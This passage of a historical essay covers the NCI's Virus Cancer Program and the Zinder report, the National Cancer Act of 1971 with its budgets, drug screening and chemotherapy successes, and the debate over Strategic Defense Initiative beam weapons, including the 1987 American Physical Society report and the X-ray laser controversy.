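| Fiscal 1958 | $0.7 million | Grants for research on viruses and cancer |
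| Fiscal 1959 | $2.0 million | The same, after Congress added $1 million |
| 1962 | $10.3 million | $7.6 million in grants and $2.7 million in contracts |
| Fiscal 1965 | $10 million | The new leukemia program, on top of existing work |
| Fiscal 1973 | $42 million | 131 contracts |

The 1973 figure comes from the program's own statement, reproduced by the Cancer History Project (1974), and averages about $320,000 per contract. The National Cancer Institute's total budget had grown greatly since the National Cancer Act of 1971, to $432 million in 1973, and the virus contracts took about a tenth of it.

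If spending rose steadily from $10 million to $42 million, the program cost about $230 million over those nine years, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. This estimate is rough and leaves out the years after 1973, but it fits Scheffler's statement that the search cost billions in present-day terms.

### The Zinder report

Complaints grew along with the budget. After President Kennedy issued a directive on conflicts of interest in 1962, Endicott had abolished the panels of outside scientists that reviewed contracts and given the job to NCI staff. The new program brought outsiders back as members of its working groups, but many of these outsiders held contracts themselves.

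Much of the criticism was about Robert Huebner, a gifted virologist who ran one of the program's three branches. *Robert J. Huebner, M.D.* (Beeman 2005), a biography by a former colleague, is openly sympathetic to him but reports the charges in detail. In December 1969 Huebner wrote to the health secretary that controlling cancer needed an effort comparable to the moon landings, though not equal in size, costing several hundred million dollars. The following August he told his associates that, with enough support, they would know the basic causes of most human cancers by 1976 and have ways to prevent and treat them.

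In December 1971 the journalist Nicholas Wade published *Special Virus-Cancer Program*, a long critical article in *Science*. His sources complained of mediocre contractors and said that grants could have produced the same advances for a sixth to a tenth of the money. They all refused to be named, and some had failed to get contracts, so their estimate is weak evidence. Wade's more credible criticism was that almost every member of the panel that reviewed Huebner's contracts had a sizeable contract from Huebner. Wade also credited the program with supplying materials to other laboratories and with research on the Epstein–Barr virus.

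In March 1973 the NCI appointed a committee under Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, to examine the program. Most members did not work mainly on cancer viruses, but Wallace Rowe, a leading tumour virologist and old colleague of Huebner's, also served. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* reported in March 1974 that the committee thought the research deserved continued support but that its administration and funding needed drastic revision. According to Beeman, the committee found that program officials dominated the review of contracts, that actual and potential contractors helped to judge proposals, and that some contracts were extensions of the officials' own laboratories. Other virologists had little chance of getting into the program. The committee also rejected the goal of a vaccine, because it thought scientists understood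 cancer too poorly to approach it as an infectious disease.

The committee was sure that the same money would have achieved much more if many more laboratories had competed for it. It could not test this, and academic scientists stood to gain from a switch to grants. But its findings about conflicts of interest do not depend on that claim. Closed review is especially risky in an immature science, because the people choosing the projects are likely to share the assumption that most needs checking.

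The program's managers replied in June 1974. They pointed out that the committee had endorsed the research itself, and said the basic issue was whether contracts were the best way to fund it. They then made many of the changes. A new committee of outside scientists began to advise on the program's direction, the managers tightened the review of proposals, and a subcommittee of the NCI's advisory board monitored the reforms and broadly approved of them in June 1975. Across the institute, the balance between grants and contracts shifted modestly, from 50–50 in 1972 to 55–45 in 1974, and virus money continued to move towards grants.

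The program still aimed for a vaccine after the report. In July 1975 The Cancer Letter (1975) reported, citing the program's director, John Moloney, that trials of an anticancer vaccine were three to four years away. At about the same time Mary Lasker, the most influential campaigner for cancer research, said in an interview for Columbia University that scientists thought they had a human leukemia virus and expected confirmation in about six months. She probably meant a candidate from Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI, which proved to be a contaminant from another primate. Moloney lost his post in December 1978, and the program ended soon afterwards, when a new NCI director, Vincent DeVita, sharply cut its funding.

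### Oncogenes, reverse transcriptase and HIV

The program never produced the vaccine it sought, but it contributed to some of the most important biology of the period. It deserves more credit for some of these discoveries than for others.

Huebner and George Todaro, another of the branch chiefs, published the oncogene hypothesis in 1969. Chickens and mice sometimes produced leukemia viruses without having caught them from other animals. The two men proposed that animals inherit the genes of such viruses in their chromosomes, including a gene that can make a cell cancerous, which they called an oncogene. They thought this gene normally stayed switched off, but that radiation, chemicals or ageing could switch it on. The program paid for this work directly. The hypothesis gave the program a reason to reconsider its plan, because if it was right, most cancer was not an infection, and the polio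 vaccine was a poor model.

These viruses carry their genes as RNA, while chromosomes consist of DNA. Most biologists believed that cells copied genetic information from DNA to RNA and never back. Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin had argued for years that these viruses must copy their RNA into DNA, partly because a drug that interferes with DNA stopped them from multiplying. In 1970 he and Satoshi Mizutani, and independently David Baltimore at MIT, found the responsible enzyme in the virus particles. It became known as reverse transcriptase, and viruses that use it to multiply in this way are called retroviruses. Temin had an ordinary NCI grant, and Baltimore had grants from the Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society. The program did not fund the discovery, but it supplied the mouse leukemia virus in which Baltimore first found the enzyme. It later distributed large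 quantities of reverse transcriptase.

Scientists in the program had isolated mutants of the virus that Rous found in his hen. These mutants turned cells cancerous at 34°C but not at 41°C, although they multiplied at both temperatures. This suggested that a single gene, *src*, caused the cancer and that the virus did not need it to reproduce. At the University of California, San Francisco, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues then used reverse transcriptase to copy the virus's RNA into radioactive DNA. They removed every piece that matched a mutant virus without *src*, which left a probe for that gene alone. In 1976 they reported that the probe stuck to the DNA of healthy chickens and other birds. So *src* was originally a normal bird gene that the virus had picked up. Researchers later found similar genes in human cells, where mutations can make them cause cancer without any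 virus.

Huebner had been right that cells carry oncogenes but wrong about where they came from. The program has a good claim to some of the credit for this result. Huebner had recruited Bishop's group, Bishop held one of the program's contracts, and the experiment relied on the kinds of mutants and enzymes that the program had developed or distributed. Bishop and Varmus won a Nobel Prize for the result in 1989.

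By the late 1970s most virologists had given up on human retroviruses. Gallo's group continued, and in 1980 it isolated one from a patient with a cancer of the T cells, a type of white blood cell. The group grew the cells with a newly discovered growth factor and looked for reverse transcriptase as a sign of the virus, which it named HTLV-1. Gallo worked in an NCI laboratory, so the government had paid for the discovery, but by then the Virus Cancer Program was being wound up, and he had never worked directly with Huebner. HTLV-1 also fits the planners' 1964 assumption almost word for word, since it is indispensable to one kind of human leukemia and stays in the body. But that leukemia is rare and occurs in adults, and the virus passes from person to person, not through the chromosomes as Huebner's theory proposed.

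When AIDS appeared in 1981, virologists therefore knew how to look for a human retrovirus. A group at the Pasteur Institute isolated HIV in 1983, detecting it by its reverse transcriptase, and Gallo's laboratory soon showed that it caused AIDS. The first effective drugs blocked reverse transcriptase. Baker quotes Anthony Fauci, who led federal research on AIDS, as tracing what scientists knew about the disease to the earlier work on viruses and cancer. The program had supported the field for more than a decade when there was no human disease to justify the work, though it did not pay for the discovery of HIV. Its contribution to AIDS research was probably its most valuable by-product, one that the 1964 plan could not have anticipated.

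### The cancer viruses that others found

James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told DeVita in 1982 that the public unfairly saw the program as a failure and that the NCI should explain how well it had spent the money. Scheffler also views the program favourably, and thinks the NCI made it possible to connect retroviruses with the genetics of cancer, which would otherwise probably have taken much longer. Watson was hardly neutral, since his laboratory specialised in tumour viruses, but the history of *src* supports both views.

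Neither verdict shows that the program was a good way to look for human cancer viruses. The two that matter most for public health, hepatitis B virus and human papillomavirus, were linked to cancer largely through work outside it. Baruch Blumberg was studying inherited differences in blood proteins in the 1960s when he came across part of the hepatitis B virus in the blood of an Aboriginal Australian. Researchers later connected it with hepatitis and then with liver cancer. The strongest evidence came from Taiwan, where Palmer Beasley's team followed 22,707 men and reported in 1981 that carriers of the virus were about 200 times as likely as other men to develop liver cancer. In Germany, Harald zur Hausen's group found a new human papillomavirus, HPV-16, in cervical cancers in 1983. Zur Hausen had some connection with the American program, having worked in Philadelphia in the 1960s with Werner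 and Gertrude Henle, whose Epstein–Barr research it supported.

Both viruses were badly suited to the program's main method, which was to look in tumours for virus particles like those found in mice and grow them in cultured cells. Papillomaviruses do not grow in ordinary cell cultures, and tumours caused by either virus often contain few or no virus particles. Huebner himself had described a more promising approach in 1962. He told the task force that scientists had first isolated most of the newer human viruses with little indication of what disease they caused, and that only studies of infected populations could separate real causes from coincidences. This is close to what happened with hepatitis B. The NCI did support some studies of this kind, but in 1964 it proposed to spend nearly four times as much on laboratory materials.

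The vaccines came after the program ended. The United States approved the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. Taiwan began vaccinating newborns in 1984, and within about ten years the rate of liver cancer in its children had fallen by roughly half. The first papillomavirus vaccine, based partly on work by NCI scientists Douglas Lowy and John Schiller, followed in 2006. In England, cervical cancer has been about 87 percent less common among women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13 than it was among earlier generations at the same age.

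The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that infections caused about 13 percent of the cancers diagnosed worldwide in 2018, excluding the common skin cancers. More than a third of these came from a stomach bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which no one suspected of causing cancer in 1964. Papillomaviruses caused nearly a third and hepatitis B about a sixth. HTLV-1, the human cancer virus most like those the program sought, causes a few thousand cases a year.

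## The National Cancer Act of 1971

The crash search for cancer viruses was seven years old when Congress decided to expand cancer research as a whole. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971. Its supporters could point to drugs that had begun to cure a few uncommon cancers, but nobody could yet explain how a normal cell becomes cancerous.

### Lasker's campaign

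Mary Lasker was the widow of an advertising millionaire who had died of cancer in 1952. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the act, she and her friends spent years persuading Congress to give medical research more than presidents asked for. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NCI's parent agency, rose from $98.5 million in fiscal 1956 to $1.4 billion in fiscal 1967. Then one of her two main allies in Congress died, the other retired, and the growth stopped. The NCI received $183 million in fiscal 1968 and $181 million in fiscal 1970, while prices rose quickly. To save money, it ordered the killing of 380 monkeys that researchers had injected with human cancer material about five years earlier. The animals were a year or two away from giving useful results.

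In 1968 Solomon Garb, a physician in Denver, published *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. He thought the space program had shown that money could buy scientific talent, that an agency did better if it reported directly to the President, and that a clearly defined goal helped greatly. Lasker gave copies to her friends and recruited Garb. In December 1969 their committee took out full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." In the text, the committee quoted Sidney Farber, the Boston doctor who was the first to treat childhood leukemia successfully with drugs, as saying that a cure was very close. It suggested a deadline of 1976, the country's bicentennial. The following summer both houses of Congress unanimously adopted that date in a resolution. Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, the NCI or the scientific community called this preposterous.

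Lasker also persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough to set up a panel of consultants and helped choose its members. The panel had 26 members, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016). Half were scientists or doctors, and the rest included several prominent Republican businessmen, whom Lasker wanted on the panel to disarm the administration. In December 1970 the panel recommended that Congress take the NCI out of NIH and make it an independent agency with a national plan. It wanted the budget to rise from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million the next year, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal 1976.

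Nixon had earlier tried to trim the cancer budget, but in January 1971 he asked for an extra $100 million and called for the kind of effort that had produced the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Three days later Senator Edward Kennedy, whom many expected to run against him in 1972, introduced a bill based on the panel's report. The historian Robin Scheffler thinks Nixon took up the cause mainly to deny it to his rivals, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. In April the advice columnist Ann Landers, a friend of Lasker's, urged her readers to write to Congress, and about a quarter of a million did. Nixon announced his own cancer program in May. The Senate passed a compromise in July, 79 to 1, and the House passed its version in November, 350 to 5.

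### Biology first or patients first

Many scientists objected that the moon landing was the wrong comparison. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* quotes Sol Spiegelman, director of cancer research at Columbia University, as saying the effort was like "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist on the Senate panel, supported the act but shared the worry. He wrote in 1971 that biologists had few answers about human cancer and had only recently been able to ask sensible questions about the cancer cell.

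Without a theory of cancer, even an excellent scientist like Spiegelman could not tell which findings mattered. After Temin and Baltimore discovered reverse transcriptase, he looked for the enzyme in some 120 leukemia patients and found that its activity rose and fell with the disease. In February 1971, Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* described such findings as strong support for the idea that viruses cause human cancer, but most human leukemias turned out to have no viral cause.

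Lasker had little patience with this objection. James Holland, a leukemia specialist on the panel, told Retro Report, a documentary producer, that when he once advised her to support more basic science, she "almost exploded" and replied that people needed medicine. Cancer was killing about 330,000 Americans a year, and doctors had often found treatments before understanding how they worked. Farber had complained since 1952 that promising compounds were not reaching patients because there were too few clinical teams to test them.

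Both sides could cite examples from the Second World War. Rettig recounts that in 1945 the government's medical advisers cited new malaria drugs as a success for coordinated research on one disease, and penicillin as a product of undirected science. Sharpless, a later director of the NCI, suspects that experience with antibiotics led people to expect a cure for cancer within five to ten years.

Supporters were right that treatment did not always have to wait for theory, since childhood leukemia was already responding to drugs that doctors only partly understood. That was a good reason to test more treatments, but not to set a deadline. Nobody could know in 1971 whether leukemia was the first of many cancers that drugs would cure or an unusually easy one. Some of the act's backers were cautious. Two weeks before the signing, the panel's chairman, Benno Schmidt, gave a speech warning against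 raising false hopes. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress* reprinted it.

### What the act changed

Congress kept the NCI inside NIH, as most medical scientists wanted, but gave it unusual independence. *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements by people who had run or overseen the program, describes the main changes:

- **Budget.** The NCI director now sends a budget request directly to the President. Before the act, four or five levels of officials could each cut it first. NIH can comment on this "bypass budget" but cannot change it. The President and Congress can still provide less.
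- **Appointments.** The President appoints the NCI director and a National Cancer Advisory Board, which advises on all the institute's work. The board replaced a council that had dealt mainly with grants. A separate three-member President's Cancer Panel reports to the White House on problems and delays.
- **Cancer centres.** Congress authorised fifteen new centres that would combine research, teaching and patient care. They followed the model of three existing ones in New York, Houston and Buffalo. By 1991 there were 28 comprehensive centres.
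- **Clinical trials.** Groups of hospitals had been testing cancer drugs together since the 1950s, pooling their patients so that they could compare treatments reliably. The new money paid for more and larger trials, and in the 1980s the NCI brought in community hospitals.

The act also made the NCI responsible for bringing proven methods of prevention, diagnosis and treatment into ordinary use. NIH had given up most of this work in the 1950s because its director thought the programs were poor.

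The act authorised $400 million for fiscal 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974. Another $90 million for bringing proven methods into use raised the total to about $1.6 billion, the figure newspapers reported. The table shows how much Congress then provided. The first two figures are from NIH and the rest are from the National Cancer Institute. The last column adjusts the amounts for consumer price inflation.

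| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 1971 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 million | $233 million |
| 1972 | $379 million | $367 million |
| 1973 | $492 million | $449 million |
| 1974 | $551 million | $453 million |
| 1975 | $692 million | $521 million |
| 1976 | $762 million | $542 million |
| 1977 | $815 million | $545 million |
| 1978 | $872 million | $542 million |
| 1979 | $937 million | $523 million |
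| 1980 | $1,000 million | $491 million |

The budget more than quadrupled in nominal terms but only about doubled in purchasing power, and most of the real increase came in the first two years. After 1976, inflation offset all further increases. The panel's billion-dollar budget arrived four years late, when a dollar bought half as much as in 1971. The institute also could not always spend what Congress voted, which probably explains why the account of the virus program gives a lower figure for 1973, $432 million.

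Congress had voted for a cure by 1976, but scientists used much of the money to build the biology they had said was missing. Critics had feared that the money would go on hit-or-miss drug trials. Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired the new advisory board for most of the 1970s, wrote in 1991 that most of it had gone to research on how cells grow, divide and become cancerous. Vincent DeVita, the NCI director from 1980 to 1988, claimed that in the 1980s the institute had about a quarter of the NIH budget but paid for half of American research in molecular biology. Both men were defending their own record, but grants, the form of support most academic scientists preferred, did grow rapidly. *Funding impact of the National Cancer Act and beyond* gives totals of $93 million for fiscal 1970 and $416 million for fiscal 1978.

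### Testing drugs on mice

The NCI's largest investment in a treatment began before the act. Rettig recounts that in 1953 a Senate subcommittee suggested a centrally directed search for cancer drugs, modelled on the wartime work on malaria. Farber and others wanted a larger and broader program with less central direction, and the subcommittee gave way. In 1955 the NCI set up a national centre for chemotherapy, or drug treatment, and put Kenneth Endicott in charge. Spending rose from $5 million in fiscal 1956 to $43.7 million in fiscal 1962, more than four times what the institute was then spending on viruses. Endicott predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow".

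Staff collected chemicals from companies and universities, along with extracts of plants and microbes, and tested them on mice with cancer. The program came to rely mainly on two mouse leukemias, L1210 and P388. Technicians injected mice in the abdomen with leukemia cells and gave some of them the test compound. Untreated mice with L1210 died after a little more than a week. If the treated mice typically lived at least 25 percent longer, the compound went on to further tests. Researchers then measured its toxicity in healthy animals, looked for a tolerable dose in patients, and compared it with other treatments in trials at several hospitals.

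By the early 1980s the institute had tested several hundred thousand compounds and extracts. According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists had found about thirty drugs for human cancers by the 1980s. Even if the program had discovered all of them, it would have found roughly one drug for every ten thousand substances tested. Some of the most important drugs came from elsewhere, including nitrogen mustard, which came from wartime research on poison gas.

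The low yield alone was not a serious fault, because each test was cheap and one good drug could save many lives. A bigger problem was that mouse leukemias grow very fast, so the screen favoured drugs that kill rapidly dividing cells and could easily miss drugs for slower tumours. Taxol, from the bark of the Pacific yew, had only a modest effect on L1210. The NCI gave it priority only in the 1970s, after it worked well against a mouse melanoma. Regulators approved it for ovarian cancer in 1992, thirty years after a botanist collected the first bark.

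### Where chemotherapy worked

Researchers also learned from the mouse leukemias how to use the drugs they had. In 1964 Howard Skipper's group in Alabama, working for the program, reported that a single surviving L1210 cell could kill a mouse, and that a given dose killed a constant fraction of the cells, however many there were. If a child has a trillion leukemia cells and each course of treatment kills 99.9 percent of those remaining, the child may seem well after one course but still has a billion. It takes four courses to get down to one cell, even if none grow back in between. This helps explain why Farber's patients improved in the 1940s and then relapsed.

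Drug resistance made matters worse. If one cell in a million happens to resist a particular drug, a trillion cells include a million that will survive it. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and arises independently, only about one cell will survive both. Doctors therefore combined several drugs that worked in different ways and kept treating patients who appeared healthy. They had the best results in three diseases:

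- **Childhood leukemia.** Before chemotherapy, half the children with acute leukemia died within four months. By about 1971, median survival at many clinics was three years. Science's *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* (2011) gives a survival rate of about 80 percent for the commonest form.
- **Hodgkin's disease.** In the 1960s DeVita and his colleagues at the NCI began treating this cancer of the lymph nodes with four drugs. One patient, the Newsweek correspondent William Gray, arrived in 1967 with cancer in his liver, spleen and spine, and his weight had fallen from 190 pounds to 119. He was back at work when he described his treatment in 1971. The combination eventually cured about half of patients with advanced disease.
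- **Testicular cancer.** In 1965 Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, was studying how electric fields affect bacteria when he noticed that they had stopped dividing. The cause was a platinum compound from his electrodes. The NCI helped to develop it as the drug cisplatin. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn at Indiana University began combining it with two other drugs, and the cure rate for widespread disease rose from below 10 percent to about 60 percent.

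The first two breakthroughs owed little to the act. Rhoads acknowledged that much of the progress in leukemia and Hodgkin's disease came just before 1971 and had created much of the enthusiasm for the act. Larger trials in the 1970s improved the treatments. Cisplatin is more plausibly a success of the expanded program, though it was discovered by accident in unrelated research.

Most solid tumours, such as those of the lung or bowel, proved much harder to cure once they had spread. Many of their cells are not dividing at any given time, so drugs that attack dividing cells kill a smaller share. If each course kills only 90 percent, a trillion cells require twelve courses instead of the four needed at 99.9 percent, and the tumour has time to regrow between them. Doctors could not simply raise the dose, because the drugs also damage the bone marrow and the gut. Cells that resist one drug often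 resist others too, since some have a molecular pump that expels several drugs at once. Testicular cancer is an exception among solid tumours because its cells are unusually prone to die when a drug damages their DNA. In 1971 no one could have predicted which cancers would be this sensitive.

Chemotherapy did help with some common cancers when doctors gave it earlier. After surgeons remove a breast tumour, far fewer cancer cells may remain, and drugs have a better chance of killing them all. Trials in the 1970s showed that giving chemotherapy after surgery, called adjuvant therapy, prevented some relapses.

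### From a chromosome to a drug

The alternative to screening was to find out what drives a cancer and design a drug to stop it. Imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukemia, is one of the clearest successes of this approach. Its history shows how long the process could take:

- **1960.** Peter Nowell and David Hungerford in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in the cancer cells of patients with this leukemia.
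- **1973.** Janet Rowley at the University of Chicago used a new staining method to show that chromosomes 9 and 22 had exchanged pieces.
- **1980.** Baltimore's laboratory at MIT found that the cancer-causing protein of a mouse leukemia virus was an unusual kind of enzyme. It attaches phosphate to one particular building block of proteins, and cells use such changes as signals to grow.
- **1982–1985.** Several groups found that the human version of the virus's gene, ABL, sits at the break in chromosome 9. In the patients it had joined a gene on chromosome 22 called BCR, and the combined gene produced an enzyme that never switched off.
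- **1990.** Researchers put the combined gene into the bone marrow of mice, which developed a similar leukemia. This was strong evidence that the gene caused the disease.
- **1992–1996.** Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy made imatinib, which blocks the enzyme. With Brian Druker in Oregon they showed that it killed the leukemia cells but spared most normal ones.
- **1998–2001.** Druker and his colleagues gave it to the first patients, and American regulators approved it three years later.

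In the main trial, 89 percent of patients were alive after five years. Before imatinib, about half of patients died within roughly that time. The drug came 41 years after the discovery of the chromosome but only 11 years after the mouse experiment.

More money in 1971 could have shortened some of these steps, but nobody could have isolated the combined gene then, because biologists did not learn to copy and read individual genes until later in the decade. The act probably helped with the work in between. Baltimore's laboratory, for example, belonged to a cancer research centre that MIT founded in 1974 with NCI support. But imatinib would almost certainly have failed the mouse screen, because L1210 cells do not depend on the enzyme it blocks.

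Chronic myeloid leukemia was also an unusually favourable target, because in its early phase it depends largely on one altered gene. Most advanced solid tumours carry many mutations, and drugs aimed at one of them usually stop working when resistant cells take over.

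## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted a system that could destroy Soviet ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars because many of its early plans relied on lasers and particle beams in space. Physicists understood such beams far better than biologists had understood cancer in 1971, so they could estimate how powerful a weapon would have to be. But nobody had built a suitable beam that was nearly that powerful, and the Soviet Union could redesign its missiles while the Americans tried.

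### What a beam weapon had to do

The best time to attack an intercontinental missile is the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when its engines are burning. The exhaust is easy to see, and all the warheads are still on one rocket. Afterwards the missile releases its warheads along with decoys, such as balloons, that follow the same path as the warheads in space.

A laser beam can easily reach a missile in time, since it crosses 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, but concentrating enough energy on one spot is much harder. A beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the mirror that focuses it. At 3,000 kilometres, a satellite's five-megawatt chemical laser with a wavelength of 2.8 millionths of a metre and a four-metre mirror would produce a spot about 2.1 metres wide and deliver about 145 watts to each square centimetre. If a missile fails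 after receiving 1,000 joules per square centimetre, a plausible figure for an unprotected booster, the laser would have to stay on the same spot for about seven seconds.

In a boost phase of 200 seconds, this laser could destroy at most 29 missiles, even if it switched targets instantly. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, so stopping a simultaneous launch would take about 50 such lasers within range. Several times as many would have to be in orbit, because most would be over other parts of the Earth at any moment.

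These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. At 1,000 kilometres the laser's spot has a ninth of the area it has at 3,000, and destroying each missile takes less than a second. But a heat-resistant coating that made missiles ten times as tough would raise the time at 3,000 kilometres to 70 seconds, and each laser could then destroy only two or three. The Soviet Union could also build boosters that burned out in 60 to 100 seconds, spin its missiles to spread the heat, or attack the satellites first.

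### The physicists' study of 1987

Physicists disagreed so sharply about Reagan's proposal that the American Physical Society, their main professional body, set up a study of beam weapons. The group was led by Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Several other members worked at military or nuclear weapons laboratories. Lubkin (1987), in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, recounts that the group saw classified information and had help from the SDI office. When the group submitted its draft in September 1986, the office considered about half of it classified. After months of rewriting and negotiation over deletions, the society released the report in April 1987.

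Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues (1987), in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Some needed far more:

| Technology | Demonstrated by 1987 | Needed for missile defence | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam | At least 20 megawatts | 100 |
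| Excimer laser, which emits short ultraviolet pulses | 10 kilojoules per pulse | 100 megajoules | 10,000 |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | 100,000 |
| Free-electron laser at a wavelength of one micrometre | 1 megawatt peak power | 0.1 to 1 terawatt | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Mirrors that correct for the atmosphere | Fewer than 100 adjustable points | Over 10,000 | 100 |

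A free-electron laser makes light by sending fast electrons through an alternating magnetic field. It was one of the more attractive candidates, but some of the physics it relied on had been worked out only in theory. Chemical lasers were closest to the required power, but their long wavelengths made the beam spread more, so they needed very large mirrors.

The group also worried about what would get past the beams. It estimated that the Soviet missile force could release half a million or more warheads and decoys. If a boost-phase defence stopped 80 percent of the missiles, the later defences would still face 100,000 objects. The satellites were also vulnerable because they followed known orbits and carried delicate mirrors and sensors. Even a laser too weak to destroy a missile might blind them.

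Bloembergen and his colleagues wrote that there was too little information to tell whether beam weapons were possible, and that an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research. They also warned against testing full-scale hardware too early, since this could freeze the technology at an inadequate level and take money from more promising ideas. The mirror program in fusion had made much the same mistake when it committed to a large machine before the small ones worked.

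### Which objections were technical

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) collects the official reply and statements from several other critics. The SDI office praised the technical chapters but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It reported that it had since operated a free-electron laser in visible light and built a particle source that produced 50 percent more current than a weapon required. These advances did not close the main gap between existing devices and a weapon. The office gave no power figure for the visible laser, and its particle accelerator had reached five million electronvolts, whereas the physicists thought a weapon needed a few hundred million.

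Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos made more specific objections. They told House Republicans that the report overstated several requirements by factors of 10 to 160, always in the pessimistic direction. Some of this can be checked against the report's own numbers:

- The physicists had put the power supply for a particle-beam weapon at one gigawatt. Wood and Canavan multiplied a current of 0.1 amperes by 100 million volts to get a ten-megawatt beam, which would need about 30 megawatts of electricity. With the higher voltage that the physicists wanted, say 300 million, the same sum gives 90 megawatts. The critics seem to have been right that a gigawatt was far too high.
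- They said SDI had already tested a chemical laser at several megawatts, so the shortfall was less than ten, not a hundred. But they conceded that no single laser had combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality. The physicists had counted only power in an acceptable beam, which is the power that matters at long range.
- Using the report's formulas, they calculated that an excimer laser needed six megawatts and not a gigawatt. The physicists also wanted it to fire 100-megajoule pulses ten times a second, which does come to a gigawatt. At six megawatts the laser could fire such a pulse only about every 17 seconds, so part of the disagreement may have been about how quickly it had to destroy its targets.
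- They put the everyday power needs of a defensive satellite at a few kilowatts, not the 100 to 700 kilowatts in the report, because SDI did not plan to put radars on its satellites. The physicists thought that precise tracking might require radar. Only a detailed design could have settled this.

Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, endorsed these objections. He also compared the report's publication to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis, which was not a technical argument. His complaint about the society's governing council was fairer. The day after the report came out, the council adopted a statement opposing any early commitment to deploy SDI, a policy judgment that went well beyond the study.

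Holmes (1987) replied to the physicists in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI. He called the study "basically good physics" but said it did not assess kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it and which SDI might deploy sooner. He was right, and the physicists had acknowledged this omission themselves. Holmes also thought they had not shown that satellites would be hard to protect. They had devoted a chapter to the subject, though government reviewers had removed some details of possible Soviet countermeasures.

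Petras Avizonis, an Air Force laser expert and a member of the study group, told a newspaper that nothing in basic science ruled the weapons out. He thought one ten-year estimate was too general for technologies at such different stages. His view fit the study's main finding better than either side's rhetoric did. Even if the critics were right about every number, nobody had yet shown that one weapon could combine the necessary power, beam quality and aim.

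### The X-ray laser

The most ambitious beam weapon would have used a nuclear explosion to energise thin rods, each of which would emit a pulse of X-rays just before the blast destroyed it. Livermore, which also worked on laser fusion, tested the idea in underground nuclear explosions. Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, promoted it to the White House. Roy Woodruff, who oversaw the research, later wrote in a memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988) that Teller's discussion with Reagan was probably a major factor in the decision to begin SDI.

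On December 22, 1983, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. He was describing Super-Excalibur, an advanced version of the laser that Livermore had never tested in a nuclear explosion.

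Woodruff drafted letters to correct both claims. He wanted to tell Keyworth that the agreement was only qualitative and that the laser was not ready for engineering. In his letter to Nitze, he described the chance of ever developing a weapon like Super-Excalibur as "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He also wrote that, at the current funding level, even the original Excalibur design would not reach its much lower brightness goal before the end of the century. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send either letter, and he did not. Woodruff did brief Nitze in person for about two hours in February 1985. He resigned as associate director that October.

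GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that nobody GAO interviewed doubted that the X-ray laser had worked as a laser, but that some figures for its power were inaccurate. The intense pulse disturbed the instrument that measured it. Livermore presented results to the SDI office in June 1985 and had to return with revised figures in July. GAO rejected a newspaper's claim that the instrument had a "design flaw" but kept its reasons classified.

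The enthusiastic claims came from more than one person. GAO investigated Woodruff's complaint and found, in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), that the laboratory's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, resembled many of those he objected to. In January 1984, for example, Woodruff had told Keyworth that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists also disagreed among themselves about the accuracy of Teller's claims. Representative Pete Stark called the investigation misleading and biased and asked for a retraction, but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

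GAO did not check the claim of a desk-sized weapon against the laboratory's official records, because the idea was then mostly theoretical. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported it. He defended Teller by saying that the letters contained many qualifiers and that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Nitze, however, was not a physicist. Secrecy made it much harder for outside scientists to challenge the claims the way they had challenged Britain's mistaken fusion announcement in 1958. No X-ray laser weapon was ever built.

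### From beams to interceptors

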